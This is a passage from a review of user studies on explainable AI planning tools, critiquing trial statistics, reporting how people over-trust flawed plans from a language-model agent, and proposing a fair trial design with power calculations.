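The only significant difference in scores favoured the original tool over the version without plans, but the paper is inconsistent about which task it occurred in. In the passage with the test results, it is in the family task, from 12 minutes onwards, with p-values of 0.022 and 0.025 from two tests. In the discussion, it is in the delivery task, with no difference in the others, and the explanation given is based on that task. The first version is probably right, since it includes exact times and values, and if so, the discussion explains a difference that the tests didn't find.

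The difference may also be a coincidence. Two changes and three tasks make six comparisons. If none of the changes had any effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be roughly 26%. Schmalz and colleagues also repeated their tests at one-minute intervals, which made false alarms more likely, although they reduced the risk by requiring two different tests to agree.

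The data are too weak to support the paper's firm conclusion that example plans offer no advantage when people have the conflicts. With 30 people per group, a trial would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. The tool also never displayed the plans, so removing them took away only the list of extra goals that a plan happened to reach.

### Free text and menus

Fouilhé and colleagues compared their chat system with menus on a larger family task. The 66 people who typed free text and the 65 who used menus had 15 minutes to get as close as they could to the maximum score of 27 points. The best selection gives up the parent's drink with friends, although no goal is worth more. Someone who starts with the most valuable goals will therefore miss the maximum, which makes the task a reasonable test of whether people understand the conflicts between goals.

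| | Free text | Menus |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

Scores with menus and with free text did not differ significantly. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.2 points in favour of menus to 1.8 in favour of free text. This rules out a large effect of either interface on this task, which the smaller trial by Schmalz and colleagues could not do.

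People with free text rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and for making the task easier. They also seemed to reach good scores in fewer rounds, but not in less time. Fewer rounds would matter if each round required a long planning run.

In the free-text group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. In the menu group, the correlation was −0.16 and not significant. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that conversational explanations build on each other better than menu answers do. But people who are more motivated, or quicker at this kind of puzzle, might both ask more questions and score higher. The question counts also aren't directly comparable between the groups, since one typed question can cover many goals.

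The earlier trial also suggests that this link isn't limited to free text. Eifler and colleagues used fixed questions in that trial and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.33 in all three tasks. With 20 people per task, none was significant by itself, but they are about as strong as the correlation for free text. To find out whether asking more questions causes better scores, a trial would have to set the number of questions allowed at random, for example by giving some people three and others as many as they liked.

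Fouilhé and colleagues didn't include a group that couldn't ask questions, because the 2022 trial had already found conflict answers useful. That trial used a different task and interface, so its result doesn't show that either version helped here. They also kept only people who had used the explanations at least once. Filtering every group this way is fairer than filtering only one, but the results then describe only people who choose to ask.

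### Trust in wrong plans

A dialogue should also help people reject plans that won't work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people recognise such plans when a language-model agent writes them. The 248 participants supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, three with correct plans and three with flawed ones. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither.

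The table covers the 63 people who couldn't change anything. He and colleagues asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

| Task | Plan's rating, out of 5 | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
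| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust barely varied, though success rates ranged from near zero to near 100%. In the clearest case, the currency task, 89% of people trusted the plan even though every run failed. The runs failed because the plan put both transactions into one step and the agent could perform only one action per step.

The paper's measure of good judgement is less clear, because it depends on the plan's rating rather than the result. People are scored as wrong for trusting the credit card plan, which worked 78% of the time. They are scored as right for trusting the Japan plan, although the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A trial should score trust against the same outcome that participants are asked to predict.

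Letting people take part didn't improve their judgement of the plans. Editing raised the currency plan's success rate only to 10–13%, and it made correct plans worse on average. It also made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating. Approving each action raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from 3–6% to 22–23%.

These people could change a plan, but the system didn't show them the consequences of a change or let them compare two plans. The trial therefore shows the limits of editing alone, and a system that also showed the consequences might do better. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date. People's readiness to trust a well-organised plan is less likely to have changed.

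### Trials with professionals

Nearly all these participants were volunteers or paid online workers with no experience of the operation they were planning for, so they couldn't contribute knowledge that the planner lacked.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two AI agents handle a simulated sector. The display showed which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant. One controller saw that an agent was treating a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, although it was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". An online worker would probably have accepted the agent's caution. But the controllers were commenting on a display in sessions meant to improve the design, so the results don't show whether asking questions leads to better decisions.

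In *U-Define* (2026), six experts from different fields each used a language-model planner on a task they chose from their own work. They entered firm and flexible requirements, then rated the system and gave interviews. The tasks all differed, so there was no common score. A study like this is a good way to find out which questions a system fails to answer, and is worth running before designing a larger trial.

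### How to run a fair trial

A fair trial needs decisions that the researchers can score, and some people who have to make them without asking questions. For the warehouse, it could work like this:

1. Train everyone on a practice task until they pass a short test about the rules and the tool.
2. Assign people at random to three groups. One can't ask questions, one can, and one sees a fixed page with the most important alternatives and conflicts. The last group shows whether any benefit comes from the dialogue or just from having more information.
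3. Give each person 12 complete plans in random order, half of them with a planted fault. In some, the fault should be something the planner can't know. For example, the instructions could say that a shelf holds only one pallet, while the model allows two.
4. Have people accept each plan, reject it or request a specific change, before a deadline.
5. Record when they ask each question, when the answer arrives, what they do in the meantime and what they decide.
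6. Take the tool away and ask which of several new changes would work. This tests understanding, which a satisfaction rating can't do.

Faults that the planner can't detect are particularly important because it generates every alternative plan from the same faulty model. Comparing two plans side by side could make the operator more confident in both when neither would work.

The main score should count both kinds of mistake:

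$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{good plan}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad plan}).$$

Someone who accepts every plan or rejects every plan scores 0, and perfect judgement scores 1. If trusting a plan counts as accepting it, the 63 people in the table above accepted about 87% of the plans rated 5 and 86% of the others, so they score about 0.01.

The trial also has to include realistic waiting. Eifler and colleagues, Schmalz and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues all computed the conflicts beforehand, so their results don't show whether an answer is still useful after a three-minute wait. In the earlier trial, four people complained about slow plans and some thought the planner had got stuck, even though the researchers had designed the tasks so that a plan would take no more than about 30 seconds. A team could delay answers by 2 seconds, 30 seconds or 3 minutes, chosen at random, and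 see how long a delay makes people stop asking or decide without the answer.

The number of people depends on the smallest difference that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ when scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people. In the trial by Fouilhé and colleagues, the standard deviation was about 4.35 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 75 people per group, and detecting 1 point would take about 300. A team that wants to show that two versions are equally good should decide beforehand how small a difference it can ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 2 points, this takes about 80 people per group.

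The analysis should count each participant in their assigned group, even those who never ask a question, because some real operators won't ask either. It should also give each person one overall score and compare scores at a time chosen in advance.

Few teams can recruit 75 controllers or rover planners. Researchers who have only a few professionals can ask each person to judge some plans with questions and others without, and vary the order and the sets of plans between people. Comparing each person's results with and without questions removes most of the variation between individuals, so a small group can provide much more information than it could if split in two.
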